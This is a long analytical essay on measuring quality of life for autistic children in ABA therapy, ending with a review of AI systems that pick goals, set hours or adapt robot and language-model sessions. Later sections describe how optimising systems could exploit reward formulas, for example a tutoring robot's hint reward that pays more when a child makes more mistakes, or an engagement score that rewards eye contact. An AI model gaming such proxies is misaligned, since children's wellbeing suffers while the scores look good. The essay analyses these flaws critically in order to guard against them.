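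The best-tested wellbeing questionnaire for autistic adults is probably the World Health Organization's WHOQOL-BREF. People answer 26 questions about the past two weeks on a five-point scale. *Re-examining the association between the age of learning one is autistic* explains that researchers convert the answers into scores from 0 to 100 for physical health, psychological health, social relationships and environment. *Enhancing the Validity of a Quality of Life Measure for Autistic People* reports that the questionnaire worked reliably in a large group of autistic adults. After consulting the autism community, the same researchers added nine questions, known as the ASQoL, on topics such as sensory overload, friendships, access to services and autistic identity.

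Most of the added questions are about acceptance and support from other people. A woman's score could rise because her employer moved her desk to a quieter room, even though her behaviour hadn't changed. The ASQoL therefore covers something that goal records miss, but it is a scale for adults and wasn't designed to judge a child's therapy. Even in research with adults, such scales are rarely used. *Quality-of-life measurement in randomised controlled trials of mental health interventions*, a review of trials with autistic adults, found only one trial that used the WHOQOL-BREF.

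People's ratings of their own wellbeing can differ from what an outsider would expect. Penner and colleagues describe the Special Needs and Autism Project, a British study that began by screening a population of about 57,000 children and followed up 121 autistic people at age 23. Only 5% lived independently and 36% had a job in the ordinary labour market, yet they rated their quality of life close to the UK average in every area except social relationships. A service that measured success by independent living would have recorded failure for nearly all of them.

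Other studies have mostly found that autistic adults report a lower quality of life than the general population does. Part of the difference may come from recruitment, since people who volunteer for a study of autism and quality of life may have more problems than people researchers found by screening.

Self-report also leaves out many people who receive developmental services. *Beyond benchmarks*, a review of quality-of-life research, notes that very few questions on the usual scales apply to minimally verbal autistic children with an intellectual disability. People who speak well can have trouble too. *I have to charge my social battery* mentions concerns that the wording of general scales leads autistic people to give invalid answers. Chown and Suckle add that some autistic people find it hard to notice signals from their own bodies or name their feelings, and that many process emotions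 with a delay. A person's answer straight after a session may therefore differ from their answer the next morning.

Ines can't complete a questionnaire, but she might be able to choose between a "good" card and a "bad" card after a morning at nursery. Staff should first check that she understands the cards. They could offer them after ten events that she almost certainly likes or dislikes, such as a favourite song or a spilled drink, and swap the cards from side to side at random. If she were guessing, she would get at least nine right only about 1% of the time. Whoever holds the cards shouldn't know what has just happened, because a helper can steer the answer without meaning to, as in facilitated communication. If Ines passes, staff have reason to believe her answers about the last half hour, but those answers don't show how her life is going as a whole. The same check works for a two-button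 communication device.

### Asking parents and staff

Researchers can ask parents for their own opinion of a child's quality of life or ask them to guess what the child would say, and the two questions can produce different answers. In *Associations between Social Experiences and Psychological Health for Autistic Youth*, researchers asked parents to guess and explicitly told them not to give their own view. They cite studies in which such guesses corresponded well with the answers of adults with autism or an intellectual disability. Family members' guesses came closer than those of professionals or care staff.

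How closely a parent's report matches the child's own also depends on the question. According to *Aligning Perspectives*, a study of autistic adolescents, earlier research found that parents and children agree more about things others can see, such as walking or going to school, than about worry, tiredness or pain. Parents' reports are therefore least reliable on feelings, which goal records also leave out. Ines's mother can say how often Ines asks for a break, but she may not know whether Ines spends the morning dreading the noise.

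*Child and Adult Factors Related to Quality of Life* compares autistic adults' own WHOQOL-BREF scores with scores from people who knew them and gave their own opinion.

| Area of life | Adults' own average | Other people's average |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 81.1 | 72.4 |
| Psychological health | 72.1 | 63.2 |
| Social relationships | 69.5 | 56.1 |
| Environment | 76.6 | 74.4 |

Only about 22 adults could rate themselves, while other people's ratings cover up to 49 adults. The comparison is still informative, because the raters gave similar scores to adults who could answer for themselves and adults who couldn't. The raters' scores were clearly lower than the adults' own on everything except the environment.

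A constant bias of this kind does little harm if the same person fills in the form every time, but it can mislead when the respondent changes. Suppose a programme teaches a young man to use a communication device, and he then takes over the questionnaire from his mother. Going by these averages, his social score could rise by 13 points even though his social life hasn't changed.

Caregivers may also overlook problems they cause. The review *Quality of life in adults with Down syndrome* found that self-reports and other people's reports differed most on independence, and that younger adults in particular felt their caregivers were holding them back. A technician who rates how much choice Ines has during sessions may likewise overlook their own part in limiting it.

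Buyers should also check whose life a scale is about. *Quality of life in parents of autistic children* describes the Quality of Life in Autism scale, which has a version for autistic people and a version for parents. Its 28 main items include "I am satisfied with my life", so parents who complete it are describing their own lives. A better score may be good news for the family, but it isn't evidence about the child. A separate part has 20 items on how much of a problem various features of autism are, and its scores could improve if the child learned to hide those features.

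### Watching for signs of happiness and distress

For children like Ines, observation may be the only measure staff can use every week. Ramey, Healy and McEnaney (2022), in *Defining and Measuring Indices of Happiness and Unhappiness in Children*, work on this approach with autistic children. They note that people often justify behaviour-analytic services by saying that they improve quality of life, yet clinics rarely measure it.

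Staff usually start by working with people who know the child well to list her signs of happiness and unhappiness. For Ines, signs of happiness might include laughing, humming and flapping her hands, and signs of unhappiness might include whimpering and pushing materials away. An observer then divides a video into short intervals and marks each one in which a sign appears. If a ten-minute video is divided into 60 ten-second intervals, and 12 contain a happy sign and nine an unhappy one, the scores are 20% for happiness and 15% for unhappiness. A second observer should score some of the videos independently.

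The list has to be individual because a standard one would include smiling and leave out flapping. An individual list also conflicts with some teaching goals. If the clinic taught Ines to keep her hands still, it would remove one of the signs that she was enjoying herself. Training her not to whimper would be just as bad, because her unhappiness score would fall and she would lose a way to tell people that something was wrong.

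*Beyond benchmarks* reports that researchers still disagree about how accurately anyone can infer a person's experience from behaviour. Observers can compare behavioural signs with what a child says only if the child can say something, and these children's signs may not mean the same as those of children who can't. A child's choices are useful extra evidence. In their 2021 reply to ABA's critics, Leaf and colleagues cite an experiment in which two children with severe behaviour disorders could choose between versions of communication training. Both preferred one that included a penalty for problem behaviour. Few adults would have predicted that choice, though two children are too few to establish a rule.

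### How a clinic could game each measure

Wellbeing measures are proxies too, and a clinic under pressure can raise any of them without improving anyone's life.

| Measure | An easy way to raise it |
|---|---|
| The person's own answers | Ask straight after a favourite activity, or praise the child for choosing the "good" card |
| Quality-of-life scales | Survey only the families who stayed, or only the clients who find the form easy |
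| Reports by parents and staff | Show parents a graph of mastered targets just before they fill in the form |
| Observed signs | Film playtime instead of drills, or reward the child for smiling |

Most of these tricks depend on the clinic deciding when to measure and whom to include. Someone outside the clinic could pick the sessions at random and keep families in the sample after they leave. Rewarding smiles is harder to guard against because it changes what a smile means, so a sign of happiness should never be a target.

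### Do children with more skills feel better later?

Cohort studies, which follow the same people for years, provide the main evidence linking the skills clinics teach to later wellbeing. Penner and colleagues summarise a 2024 review by Tafolla and Lord of 13 such studies, with 65 to 6,091 participants and follow-up periods of 4 to 23 years. Children with better adaptive (everyday) skills tended to have fewer symptoms of anxiety and depression as adults. The link between IQ and these symptoms was inconsistent.

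The Special Needs and Autism Project produced conflicting results. Adaptive skills, IQ and autistic traits in childhood predicted where people lived at 23, their education and employment, and their physical health, but nothing the researchers had measured in childhood predicted mental health, friendships or the other aspects of quality of life. The sample may have been too small to settle the conflict. With 121 people, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.25, so it could easily have missed a weaker one.

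Even if the review is right that the correlation exists, it doesn't follow that teaching a child more skills makes her less anxious later. Family circumstances could explain part of the correlation. In a Canadian cohort that Penner and colleagues describe, children were more likely to do well in adaptive skills if their families had higher incomes and functioned better, and both could plausibly protect mental health too. Early anxiety could also hold skills back. A girl who is frightened of the nursery toilet may not learn to use it, and Tafolla and Lord found that early anxiety and depression strongly predict later symptoms.

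Even if skills protect mental health, the benefit of a single programme may be small. In the randomised trials that Project AIM combined, naturalistic programmes improved adaptive behaviour by 0.23 standard deviations. If that gain lasted into adulthood, and each standard deviation of adaptive skill lowered anxiety by 0.2 standard deviations (a figure invented for this example), the programme would reduce anxiety by 0.23 × 0.2 = 0.046 standard deviations. A trial would need about 7,400 children in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this. The lack of a trial showing such a benefit is therefore weak evidence against it, and a vendor who claims to have observed it among a few hundred children is probably mistaken.

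The cohort evidence also shows little about which skills matter, because an adaptive behaviour score combines skills as different as asking for help, getting dressed and playing with others. There is some separate evidence on friendship. Tafolla and Lord found that good relationships with peers at school age seemed to protect autistic adolescents against later depression, and an observational study of more than 300 autistic and non-autistic young people linked better friendships with fewer depressive symptoms. Again, depression could be the cause, since depressed teenagers often withdraw from their friends. A child can also meet a target such as "takes turns in a board game for five minutes" without having a friend.

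### How often researchers look for harm

Researchers who test autism interventions rarely check whether the interventions harm participants. *Maximizing the Quality and Reporting Standards of Autism Intervention Science* cites a Project AIM review of 289 reports on early intervention. Only 10% of the reports mentioned adverse events, which are harms to participants that occur during a study, whether or not the treatment causes them. Eight reports, fewer than 3%, described any procedure for tracking adverse events.

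An earlier review of 150 reports also looked at why children dropped out. Only 11 reports mentioned adverse events. But of the 54 that gave reasons for withdrawal, ten gave reasons that the reviewers classed as adverse events, and eight gave reasons that they attributed to the intervention. The results may therefore leave out the children who did worst, counting them only as dropouts.

With so little monitoring, Leaf and colleagues' statement that no data link any number of hours of ABA with harmful results is little evidence of safety. Researchers also have financial reasons not to look for harm. *Maximizing the Quality and Reporting Standards* reports that conflicts of interest are widespread in this field and that researchers rarely disclose them. For example, many researchers study interventions that they developed or are paid to provide.

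Behaviour analysts find side effects when they look for them. Leaf and colleagues cite an analysis of extinction as a treatment for self-injury. Extinction means withholding whatever used to reward a behaviour. Half of the 30 participants became aggressive or showed a temporary burst of self-injury. These effects were less common when staff also rewarded an alternative behaviour.

Recording harm isn't especially difficult, even with children who barely speak. *Using music to assist language learning in autistic children*, a small randomised trial with minimally verbal children, included a category for "unintended effects", which covered clear distress beyond the child's usual behaviour and any negative effect on quality of life. The researchers relied on parents to recognise these effects. They recorded no adverse events, and only three sessions ended because a child became distressed.

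The protocol *Intensive Interaction for children and young people* describes a larger trial for children with profound and multiple learning disabilities. Its researchers will ask about worse sleep, reduced communication, new challenging behaviour and out-of-character distress in both the treatment and comparison groups. The comparison is important because every child has bad weeks. If Ines slept badly in March, her clinic couldn't tell whether the programme was responsible, but it could tell if children in the programme slept worse on average than similar children outside it. The plan relies on staff and parents to come forward with concerns, so it will probably miss some.

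### Masking

Chown and Suckle suspect that a child who learns to keep her hands quiet may go on to mask, and studies have found that masking correlates with poorer mental health. Constant self-monitoring may wear people down, anxious people may hide more of themselves, or bullying may cause both the hiding and the distress. To show that a goal does harm in this way, researchers would have to follow children who had been taught to suppress a trait, compare them with similar children who had not, and measure both masking and mental health years later, which nobody appears to have done.

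Masking can also harm a person by hiding their needs from professionals. Penner and colleagues cite a review that lists it among several reasons clinicians miss or delay diagnosing autistic girls and women, who then wait longer for support. A programme could have a similar effect after diagnosis. If Ines learned to sit still and look attentive while the noise hurt her, the next assessor might decide that she no longer needed a quiet corner.

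### Adults' accounts and the post-traumatic stress survey

Some autistic adults say that therapy in childhood harmed them. *Affirming Neurodiversity within Applied Behavior Analysis*, an article for behaviour analysts, quotes the autistic writer Sparrow, who recalls being pushed by adults past the point of tears and learning that only compliance would end it. Sparrow writes of still having emotional scars decades later. The article also cites another critic, Lynch, who argues that children who can't withdraw from therapy learn to comply with distressing demands, which leaves them vulnerable to abuse.

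We can't estimate from accounts like these how many children have such experiences, and people who had a good or forgettable time have less reason to write about it. But the accounts show a specific weakness in the record. Handing over a card is scored as correct whether a child wants a break or wants the session to stop, and the child who wants it to stop may even reach mastery faster.

Kupferstein (2018) tried to measure the harm in *Evidence of increased PTSD symptoms in autistics exposed to applied behavior analysis*. Kupferstein, who is autistic, ran an online survey of 243 autistic adults and 217 caregivers of autistic people. Among the autistic people who had received ABA, 46% met the survey's threshold for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). They were 86% more likely to meet it than those who had not received ABA, which implies a rate of about 25% in the latter group. Adults who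 had received ABA were 41% more likely to meet the threshold, and children were 130% more likely. Kupferstein predicted that nearly half of children who receive ABA would meet the PTSD criteria four weeks after starting.

Behaviour analysts criticised the survey within months. In *Evaluating Kupferstein's claims of the relationship of behavioral intervention to PTSS*, Leaf, Ross and colleagues (2018) objected to leading questions, an unvalidated questionnaire, unconfirmed diagnoses and incomplete descriptions of the therapies. They also objected to how Kupferstein selected respondents, who came from social media, support groups and similar channels. According to *Ins and Outs of Applied Behavior Analysis (ABA) Intervention*, at least half came through an autism research registry, which is better than relying on social media alone.

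Selection could still have a large effect. Suppose 25% of people who had ABA have PTSD, the same rate as everyone else, but those with PTSD are two and a half times as likely to answer a survey about it. The survey would then get 625 responses from people with PTSD for every 750 from people without it, giving a PTSD rate of 45%. There is no evidence that this happened, but Kupferstein's design can't rule it out.

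The groups probably differed in other ways. The adults in the survey were diagnosed at an average age of 25, so many could not have had ABA for autism as small children. Those who had it were presumably diagnosed earlier, perhaps because they had greater difficulties. Caregivers reported the children's symptoms, although parents are least accurate about inner states.

Post-traumatic stress is also common among autistic adults who weren't selected for having had ABA. In another online survey, 44% of 677 autistic adults met the criteria for PTSD. *Trauma and PTSD Symptoms* compared 446 autistic adults aged 40 to 90 with non-autistic people of the same age and gender, and found that the autistic adults reported more trauma and more symptoms. Most of them grew up before ABA was common, so something else must explain most of their symptoms. These studies don't show that ABA is harmless, but they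 make it hard to attribute the 46% to the therapy.

Chown, Hughes and colleagues (2019) defended the survey in *Response to Leaf et al.'s critique of Kupferstein's finding*. Chown is the critic who took part in the 2026 dialogue. They accept that the survey has methodological problems but note that Kupferstein worked alone and without funding, while an ABA interest group and an anonymous supporter of ABA paid for the critique. That funding is a good reason to check the critique carefully, but the faults it lists are real. Chown and colleagues also say that Kupferstein's predictions follow from the findings, but the four-week prediction doesn't, because surveying people once can't establish when their symptoms began.

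No independent team seems to have repeated the survey. *The Assessment and Treatment of Post-traumatic Stress Disorder in Autistic People* lists a second paper by Kupferstein, in which 42% of those exposed to ABA had symptoms. That paper also has 460 respondents, so it probably uses the same data. The two sides propose similar next steps. Chown and colleagues want researchers with no ties to any therapy to investigate. Leaf and colleagues (2021) call for a large study of former clients, with authors who aren't behaviour analysts and evaluators who don't know the study's purpose.

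### Hospital admissions among children who received ABA

*Mental health outcomes associated with applied behavior analysis* (2025), the largest study of harm so far, used insurance claims to match 17,120 privately insured autistic people under 18 who had received ABA with the same number who had no record of it. The ABA group had 30% higher odds of a mental health hospitalisation. If 20 in every 1,000 children without ABA had such a hospitalisation (an illustrative figure), about 26 in every 1,000 would in the ABA group.

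Claims data do not depend on who answers a survey, but they can still be biased by which children get the treatment. Doctors may recommend ABA more often for children who hurt themselves or other people, and these children are more likely to be hospitalised regardless of treatment. Matching removes this bias only if the records show how severe each child's difficulties were, and insurance claims usually record this poorly.

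The researchers also divided the ABA group by how much therapy each child had received. They found no relationship between the amount of ABA and PTSD, suicidality or length of stay in hospital. If ABA often caused trauma, we might expect more PTSD among children who received more ABA, so this finding counts somewhat against that idea. But claims include only PTSD that a clinician has diagnosed and billed for, so they could miss most cases among children who can't describe their symptoms. The study also stops at 18, while many of the accounts of harm come from adults.

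*Questioning the growing use of an autism therapy* (Feldscher, 2026), a news article from Harvard's school of public health about Ne'eman's views, refers to "mounting evidence" that ABA is frequently ineffective and often harmful. The evidence of harm is strong enough that every programme should check for harm, but too weak to show how often it occurs or whether ABA causes it.

### Which goals can stand in for wellbeing

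No kind of goal comes close to meeting Prentice's criteria, because nobody has compared programmes on both goals met and wellbeing. However, the evidence does justify treating some goals as better signs of wellbeing than others.

| Kind of goal | As a stand-in for wellbeing | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Communication and self-care that the child uses in daily life | Some support | Children with better adaptive skills tend to have less anxiety and depression later, but one good cohort found no link |
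| Friendships the child enjoys | Some support | Good peer relationships go with fewer depressive symptoms |
| Eye contact on request, fewer repetitive movements | Evidence against | Most autistic adults reject these goals, and masking goes with poorer mental health |
| Doing what adults say | Some evidence against | First-person accounts describe compliance as a way to escape distress |
| Less self-injury | Untested | Less injury is a benefit in itself, but it may not mean that the cause has gone |
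| Matching, naming colours and similar exercises | Untested | Any benefit depends on what the skill leads to |
| Total number of goals met | Untested | The total mixes all of the above |

Adaptive behaviour scales record skills as people use them at home and at nursery, so the supporting evidence for communication and self-care applies to those skills and not to Ines's score with her technician.

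Some of the evidence against reducing repetitive movements comes from autistic adults, who described stimming as useful, "serving to contain or control excess emotion", in research that Leaf and colleagues quote. Leaf and colleagues also cite studies in which repetitive behaviour had a negative impact on the person. The behaviour can help some people and harm others, or do either to the same person at different times, so staff would need to know which applies before they recorded fewer hand flaps as progress.

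Self-injury needs similar care, even though almost everyone wants to reduce it. A boy who hits his head because his ear hurts may stop when staff block his hand every time. The graph would show complete success while he still had an ear infection. A doctor should look for a source of pain before anyone treats the lower count as a sign that he feels better.

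## How existing AI systems select goals and adjust teaching

Software could use Ines's records to propose the goals that an analyst would probably set for her, to forecast how soon she will master the break card, or to change her teaching by itself so that she masters as many targets as possible. Researchers describe most such systems as "personalised", but a buyer can't tell from that word what the software may change or what number its developers judge it by.

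### Imitating, predicting and optimising

An imitation system learns from clinicians' past decisions, and its developers judge it by how often its decisions match a clinician's. A prediction system estimates an unknown outcome, such as whether Ines will get the next trial right, and its developers check how accurate its estimates are. An optimising system tries an action, receives a reward and changes its policy to increase later rewards. Its designers define the reward, often as a formula applied to the child's recorded performance.

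Suppose most analysts used to teach children like Ines to make eye contact on request. An imitating system would propose that goal for her too. A predicting system might correctly forecast that she would need 40 sessions to master it. An optimising system rewarded for each mastered target would probably replace it with a target she could master sooner. But if Ines could learn to make eye contact quickly, the system would teach it however much she disliked it.

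Only the optimising system is built to increase the number of recorded goals children meet, so only it can cause proxy drift by itself. An imitating system repeats clinicians' mistakes, but its score doesn't improve when children meet more goals. A forecast has no effect until somebody acts on it. But if Ines's clinic always picked the targets with the best forecasts, the staff and the software together would be optimising the recorded goals.

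### Copying goals from similar children

*Machine learning-based ABA treatment recommendation and personalization for autism spectrum disorder* (Kohli, Kar and colleagues, 2022) describes an early attempt, in India, to select ABA goals with machine learning. It used six months of records from 29 autistic children aged two to six. Therapists set the goals and met the families online each week. Parents did the teaching at home and logged the results in an app.

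The simpler of the two methods turns each child into a list of numbers: age, gender, a VB-MAPP score for language and learning skills, and several SRS-2 scores for autistic features. It then compares two children's lists, P₁ and P₂, by cosine similarity:

similarity = (P₁ · P₂) / (‖P₁‖ × ‖P₂‖)

The software multiplies the matching entries in the two lists, adds the results and divides the total by the product of the lists' vector lengths. A result of 1 means the lists have the same proportions. The software then recommends the goals of the three most similar children.

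This measure can make quite different children look alike. Suppose Ines is 3, with a VB-MAPP score of 40 and an SRS-2 score of 70, and a boy is 5, with scores of 60 and 80. Their similarity is 0.99, because the large SRS-2 scores dominate the sum and age has little effect. Kohli and colleagues treat anything above 0.5 as strong similarity. A designer using this method should first put all the entries on a common scale.

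The researchers tested the recommendations against each therapist's actual plan, which they treated as correct. Accuracy averaged 84% for individual targets and 83% for the broader domains they belong to, such as imitation or making requests. On average, between 85% and 90% of the recommended targets were in the child's plan, and the recommendations covered 96% of the plan. Together with the accuracy for targets, these figures imply that roughly eight or nine in ten of the targets under consideration were in the plan, so a program that recommended every target would have been about as accurate.

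The researchers also measured "effectiveness", the share of recommended targets that the child mastered, which was 90% for the similarity method over the six months. But the study was retrospective, so the software hadn't chosen any child's goals. Children rarely master what nobody teaches them, so the 90% mostly describes targets that the therapists had picked. To judge whether the software chose better than the therapists, we would need the share of the therapists' own targets that the children mastered, but the paper gives figures only for the two algorithms.

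The other method, collaborative filtering, comes from online shops, which use it to recommend products that similar customers bought. The software gives each child and each target a list of 20 numbers. It adjusts these numbers until multiplying a child's list by a target's list gives a high result for targets in that child's plan and a low result for the rest. If a target outside the plan still gets a high result, the software recommends it. With only 29 children and 20 numbers for each child, the software could easily memorise the plans without finding any general pattern.

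A shop can give more weight to products that a customer clearly liked. The children hadn't rated anything, so Kohli and colleagues used each child's SRS-2 score as the "preference". The software therefore gives the most weight to reproducing the plans of the children with the most visible autistic features, and it uses no information about what the children liked.

Collaborative filtering did much worse on effectiveness, at 58%. Kohli and colleagues attribute this mainly to the small amount of data, especially at the start of treatment, when the software has no history to learn from. The comparison was also uneven, because one method drew on the three most similar children and the other made five recommendations from the whole group.

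The weaker method may still be more important for a buyer to understand, because it goes beyond imitation and also uses the number of days each child took to master each skill. With more data, such a system could learn to prefer skills that children master quickly, such as colour names.

Neither method used a measure of wellbeing. The therapists repeated the VB-MAPP and SRS-2 at months four and six, but the researchers did not use the changes in scores to judge the recommendations. They acknowledge that systems trained to match clinicians' prescriptions usually do not account for whether patients get better.

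They also have a good reason to want such software. They say about 80% of children with an autism diagnosis live in places with few resources, where there may be no analyst to write a plan. There, a draft based on similar children could well be better than nothing. Each goal in the draft would still have to pass the same screen as any other.

### Deciding how many hours a child gets

Forta, an American ABA provider, has developed a model that recommends how many hours of treatment to give, not which goals to set. Maharjan, Garikipati and colleagues (*Machine learning determination of applied behavioral analysis treatment plan type*, 2023) used data from the intake forms of 359 people aged 1 to 50 to train it to choose between comprehensive treatment (more than 20 and up to 40 hours a week) and focused treatment (10 to 20 hours a week).

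The model uses 30 pieces of information from the form, including age, earlier ABA, the parents' goals and whether a parent has a history of depression or substance abuse. It combines 100 small decision trees, each at most two questions deep and built to correct errors left by the trees before it. The most influential item was how well the person could bathe without help.

Maharjan and colleagues' model predicts the number of hours that an analyst prescribed and an insurer authorised, so it imitates those decisions. Its predictions are not evidence that anybody was better off with the hours they got. It also tends to continue past levels of treatment, because people who had previously received more hours of ABA were more likely to get the comprehensive plan.

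The researchers set aside 71 people's forms for the test, and the model agreed with the clinicians on 57 of them (80%). Always answering "focused" would have matched the clinicians on 52 (73%). A fairer measure of the model's skill is how often it correctly ranks two people picked at random, one from each treatment group. It did this about 90% of the time, compared with 77% for a simple formula that the researchers built from professional guidelines.

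The model assigned 25 people to comprehensive treatment, but clinicians had prescribed focused treatment, which involves fewer hours, for ten of them. These were ten of the model's 14 errors. Maharjan and colleagues consider them less serious than the other errors because, they argue, extra hours do not reduce the benefits of treatment, although they accept that extra hours use scarce staff. They set the model's threshold so that it would miss few people who needed comprehensive treatment.

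This reasoning leaves out the burden on the child and the provider's financial gain. If the model moved Ines from 15 hours a week to 30, the extra hours would bring the provider about $620 to $1,360 a week at the 2025 Medicaid rates for a technician. All the researchers worked for Forta, which also treated the patients. Their financial interest doesn't make the model wrong, but a buyer should ask who chose the threshold and how many people would get fewer hours if it were stricter.

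Small choices in preparing the data can also matter. The model's aggression score is the frequency of a person's aggression multiplied by its severity, and any frequency below weekly counts as zero. A boy who seriously injures somebody once a month therefore scores zero, the same as a boy who is never aggressive.

A later review of Forta's records doesn't involve AI, but it shows what a working provider can use to judge its results. *Parent-Led Applied Behavior Analysis to Impact Clinical Outcomes* (2024) covers 30 patients whose parents trained for at least 40 hours, taught their own children and logged each attempt in the company's app. The only outcome is the share of attempts that succeeded. The parents both taught the children and scored their attempts, and the review excluded anyone with incomplete records or less than 90 days of data, so families who gave up early are missing. The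 researchers used the Vineland, which measures everyday skills, only to sort the goals into categories.

Success rates rose in most groups over the first 16 weeks. They clearly rose among the eight patients who received less than 80% of their prescribed hours, but showed no overall trend among the 11 who received at least 95% (a correlation with time of 0.02). These groups are small and differ in age, so the result doesn't show that fewer hours are better, but it also doesn't support the idea that more hours lead to faster progress. If Forta or anyone else built a system to raise this success rate, the system could do so most easily by giving children more practice at things they can already do.

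### A robot that learns how hard to make a game

In *Long-Term Personalization of an In-Home Socially Assistive Robot for Children with Autism* (2019), Clabaugh, Mahajan and colleagues at the University of Southern California tested an optimiser with 17 autistic children aged three to seven. They put a small tabletop robot called Kiwi in each child's home, where it worked without an operator for at least 30 days and families could switch it on and off as they liked. Kiwi played a space explorer who needed help, and the child helped by playing maths games on a tablet.

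Kiwi chose the difficulty of each game and how detailed its hints were. It used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every situation. For difficulty, the table had 50 entries, one for each of five levels in ten games. After each result, Q-learning updates the relevant entry:

new value = old value + α × (reward + γ × best value available next − old value)

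Here α sets how fast the values change and γ sets how much future rewards count. If α is 0.5 and γ is 0, a value of 2 rises to 3 after a reward of 4. Over time the robot chooses the levels with the highest values more often.

The reward for difficulty was the level, from 1 to 5, if the child made no more than five mistakes, and minus the level if she made more. Suppose Ines could stay within five mistakes 95% of the time at level 2 and 70% of the time at level 5. The average reward would be 2 × 0.95 − 2 × 0.05 = 1.8 at level 2 and 5 × 0.7 − 5 × 0.3 = 2.0 at level 5. The robot would learn to choose level 5, even though she would make more than five mistakes in three games out of ten. The formula doesn't account for whether a child enjoys the challenge or ends up in tears.

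The reward for hints has a stranger property. Hints ran from level 1, a reminder of the task, to level 4, which practically gave the answer. With f for the hint level, m for mistakes and h for requests for help, the reward was:

reward = −f / (m + h + 1) + 5, if the child made no more than five mistakes

After more than five mistakes, the robot lost the 5 points. The designers wanted it to give as little help as possible without penalising it too much when a child was struggling. The table shows the reward for a child who asks for no help.

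| Mistakes | Reward with hint level 1 | Reward with hint level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.50 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 4.75 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 4.83 | 4.33 |
| 6 | −0.14 | −0.57 |

For the same hint, the formula gives the robot a higher reward when the child makes more mistakes, up to five. A slightly confusing hint could be rewarded more than one that helped the child immediately. Nothing suggests that Kiwi learned to exploit this, and it had little data to learn from. A child who played all ten games in each of 20 sessions would produce 200 results for difficulty, or about four for each entry in the table. But a system with thousands of users could find such a flaw, and anyone can check for it beforehand by putting a few numbers into the formula.

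Clabaugh and colleagues report that every child improved at maths, although one missed the final assessment. They had no control group, which they justify by saying that autistic children differ greatly from one another. Young children who practise maths for a month will probably improve anyway, and these children were also in full-time education and therapy. To find out whether the adaptation helped, the researchers could have given some children the same robot with levels chosen at random.

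A simpler alternative is a fixed rule, such as moving up a level after a certain share of correct answers. Clabaugh and colleagues describe a month-long study from 2018 in which Brian Scassellati and colleagues had autistic children use a robot with this kind of rule. The children's attention to adults improved even when the robot wasn't there, which is more useful to know than whether they got better at the robot's games. Such a rule still depends on the success rate, but an analyst can read it and predict what it will do, and it doesn't search for new ways to raise a score.

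### Rewarding engagement

Designers can also reward a system for keeping the child engaged, which may seem to take her experience into account. *Personalised Robot Behaviour Modelling for Robot-Assisted Therapy in the Context of Autism* (Stolarz, Mitrevski and colleagues, 2022) tests this with a memory game. A robot reads out three, five or seven emotions, and the player taps the matching pictures in order. The robot can change the sequence length or make encouraging or challenging comments.

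The researchers tested the game score, estimated engagement, and both together as rewards. They collected data from 20 adults without autism, all master's students or research staff, and sorted them into two groups by similarity of behaviour. For each group they built a model that predicts how likely a player is to succeed and how engaged the player will be. They then trained the robot's software on players simulated by these models. Prediction is therefore one part of this optimising system.

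Simulation was necessary because the software needed 1,000 to 2,000 sessions to find the best policy. At five sessions a week, even 1,000 sessions would take a child almost four years. Any system that adapts to a child within weeks must therefore rely heavily on data from other people, and its first choices for Ines will depend on who those people were.

At least in simulation, the choice of reward changes what the software does. The simulated players got the worst game scores when the software was rewarded for engagement alone. The less engaged group became less engaged when the reward was the game score alone than under the other rewards. Combining the two rewards helped that group but made little difference to the group that was already engaged.

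The robot's software estimates engagement from the player's head position, gaze and facial movements. The researchers trained it by asking people to act engaged and disengaged, and it was right about 85% of the time. Some players preferred to listen with their eyes closed, which distorted the estimate.

This problem could easily be worse with autistic children. Ines may listen best while looking at the floor, and the robot would count this as disengagement. It would then favour whatever made her look up. Her analyst rejected eye contact as a goal, but the reward would reintroduce it without anyone deciding to. Stolarz and colleagues write that the method needs dedicated experiments with autistic children. Such experiments should also compare the engagement score with each child's own signs of interest, since a child can watch a robot closely out of fear.

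### Language models that run sessions and write plans

Newer systems use large language models, which can hold a conversation or write a whole treatment plan. *From Synthesis to Clinical Assistance* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2026) presents ASDAgent, in which one program plays the therapist and another simulates an autistic child. The study used 764 transcribed conversations between therapists and 83 autistic children. The main version of ASDAgent runs on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, so its weaknesses may not appear in versions built on newer models.

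The therapist program classifies the child's last reply and picks a strategy, such as giving an instruction, helping partly or fully, or praising the child. It writes a line to carry out that strategy, then corrects the line by removing anything that belongs to a different strategy. It can repeat these steps several times before pausing for the child to answer, but a fixed rule makes it pause after every instruction. The correction step changed about a quarter of the program's lines, which suggests that the language model often departs from ABA procedure without this step.

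To test the program, the researchers gave it real conversations up to a certain point and compared its next move with the therapist's. They report that the strategies matched nearly 80% of the time. They also list a score of 73%, for what seems to be the same version, on a measure that penalises both missing and unnecessary strategies. The conversations had already taken place with human therapists, although the paper describes the test as "real autism intervention". Lai and colleagues state that no autistic child has used the program, and they recommend it only for training therapists or making suggestions that a therapist reviews.

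ASDAgent imitates therapists, so it scores well when it matches what the therapist did, whether or not the therapist was right. If a therapist kept going with an exhausted child, the program scores well by keeping going too. It also works only with text. Ines speaks only a few words, and the text would leave out her tone of voice, her whimpering and the way she turns her back.

The simulated child has a similar gap. It can give a relevant, irrelevant or repetitive reply, or fail to respond, and the researchers estimated the rate of each from the real conversations. No category covers a child who is upset or wants to stop. This may not matter much for practice conversations, but an optimising system trained with the simulated child would learn its policy without ever encountering a refusal.

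*Virtual Speech Therapist* (Sheikh, Marmaroli and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that drafts therapy plans for people who stutter. It analyses a recording and labels repetitions, blocks (when a word gets stuck) and other events. One language-model program then writes a plan, another criticises it, and the first revises it, usually twice. Both programs use the same Google model, so the criticism is closer to self-review than to an independent opinion. A speech therapist can approve the plan, reject it or ask for changes.

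The researchers tried the system on 16 recordings of adults aged 20 to 35. One speech therapist, who is also an author of the paper, reviewed the plans. No client received a plan. The therapist found the plans generally clear but had to correct several. Four introduced techniques for speaking more fluently before dealing with fear, avoidance and physical struggle. In another case, the software had labelled fillers such as "um" as drawn-out sounds, but the therapist thought the speaker might be using the fillers to avoid stuttering.

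These corrections matter because people can hide a stutter by swapping a difficult word for an easy one or by saying nothing. Sheikh and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Boyle and Rosen, in which people who reported more concealment had a lower quality of life, however severe their stutter sounded. A program that counted stutters in recordings would score concealment as progress, much as a count of hand flaps can fall when a child masks. When one recording had no obvious stutter, the system sensibly suggested a fuller assessment in case the speaker was hiding one.

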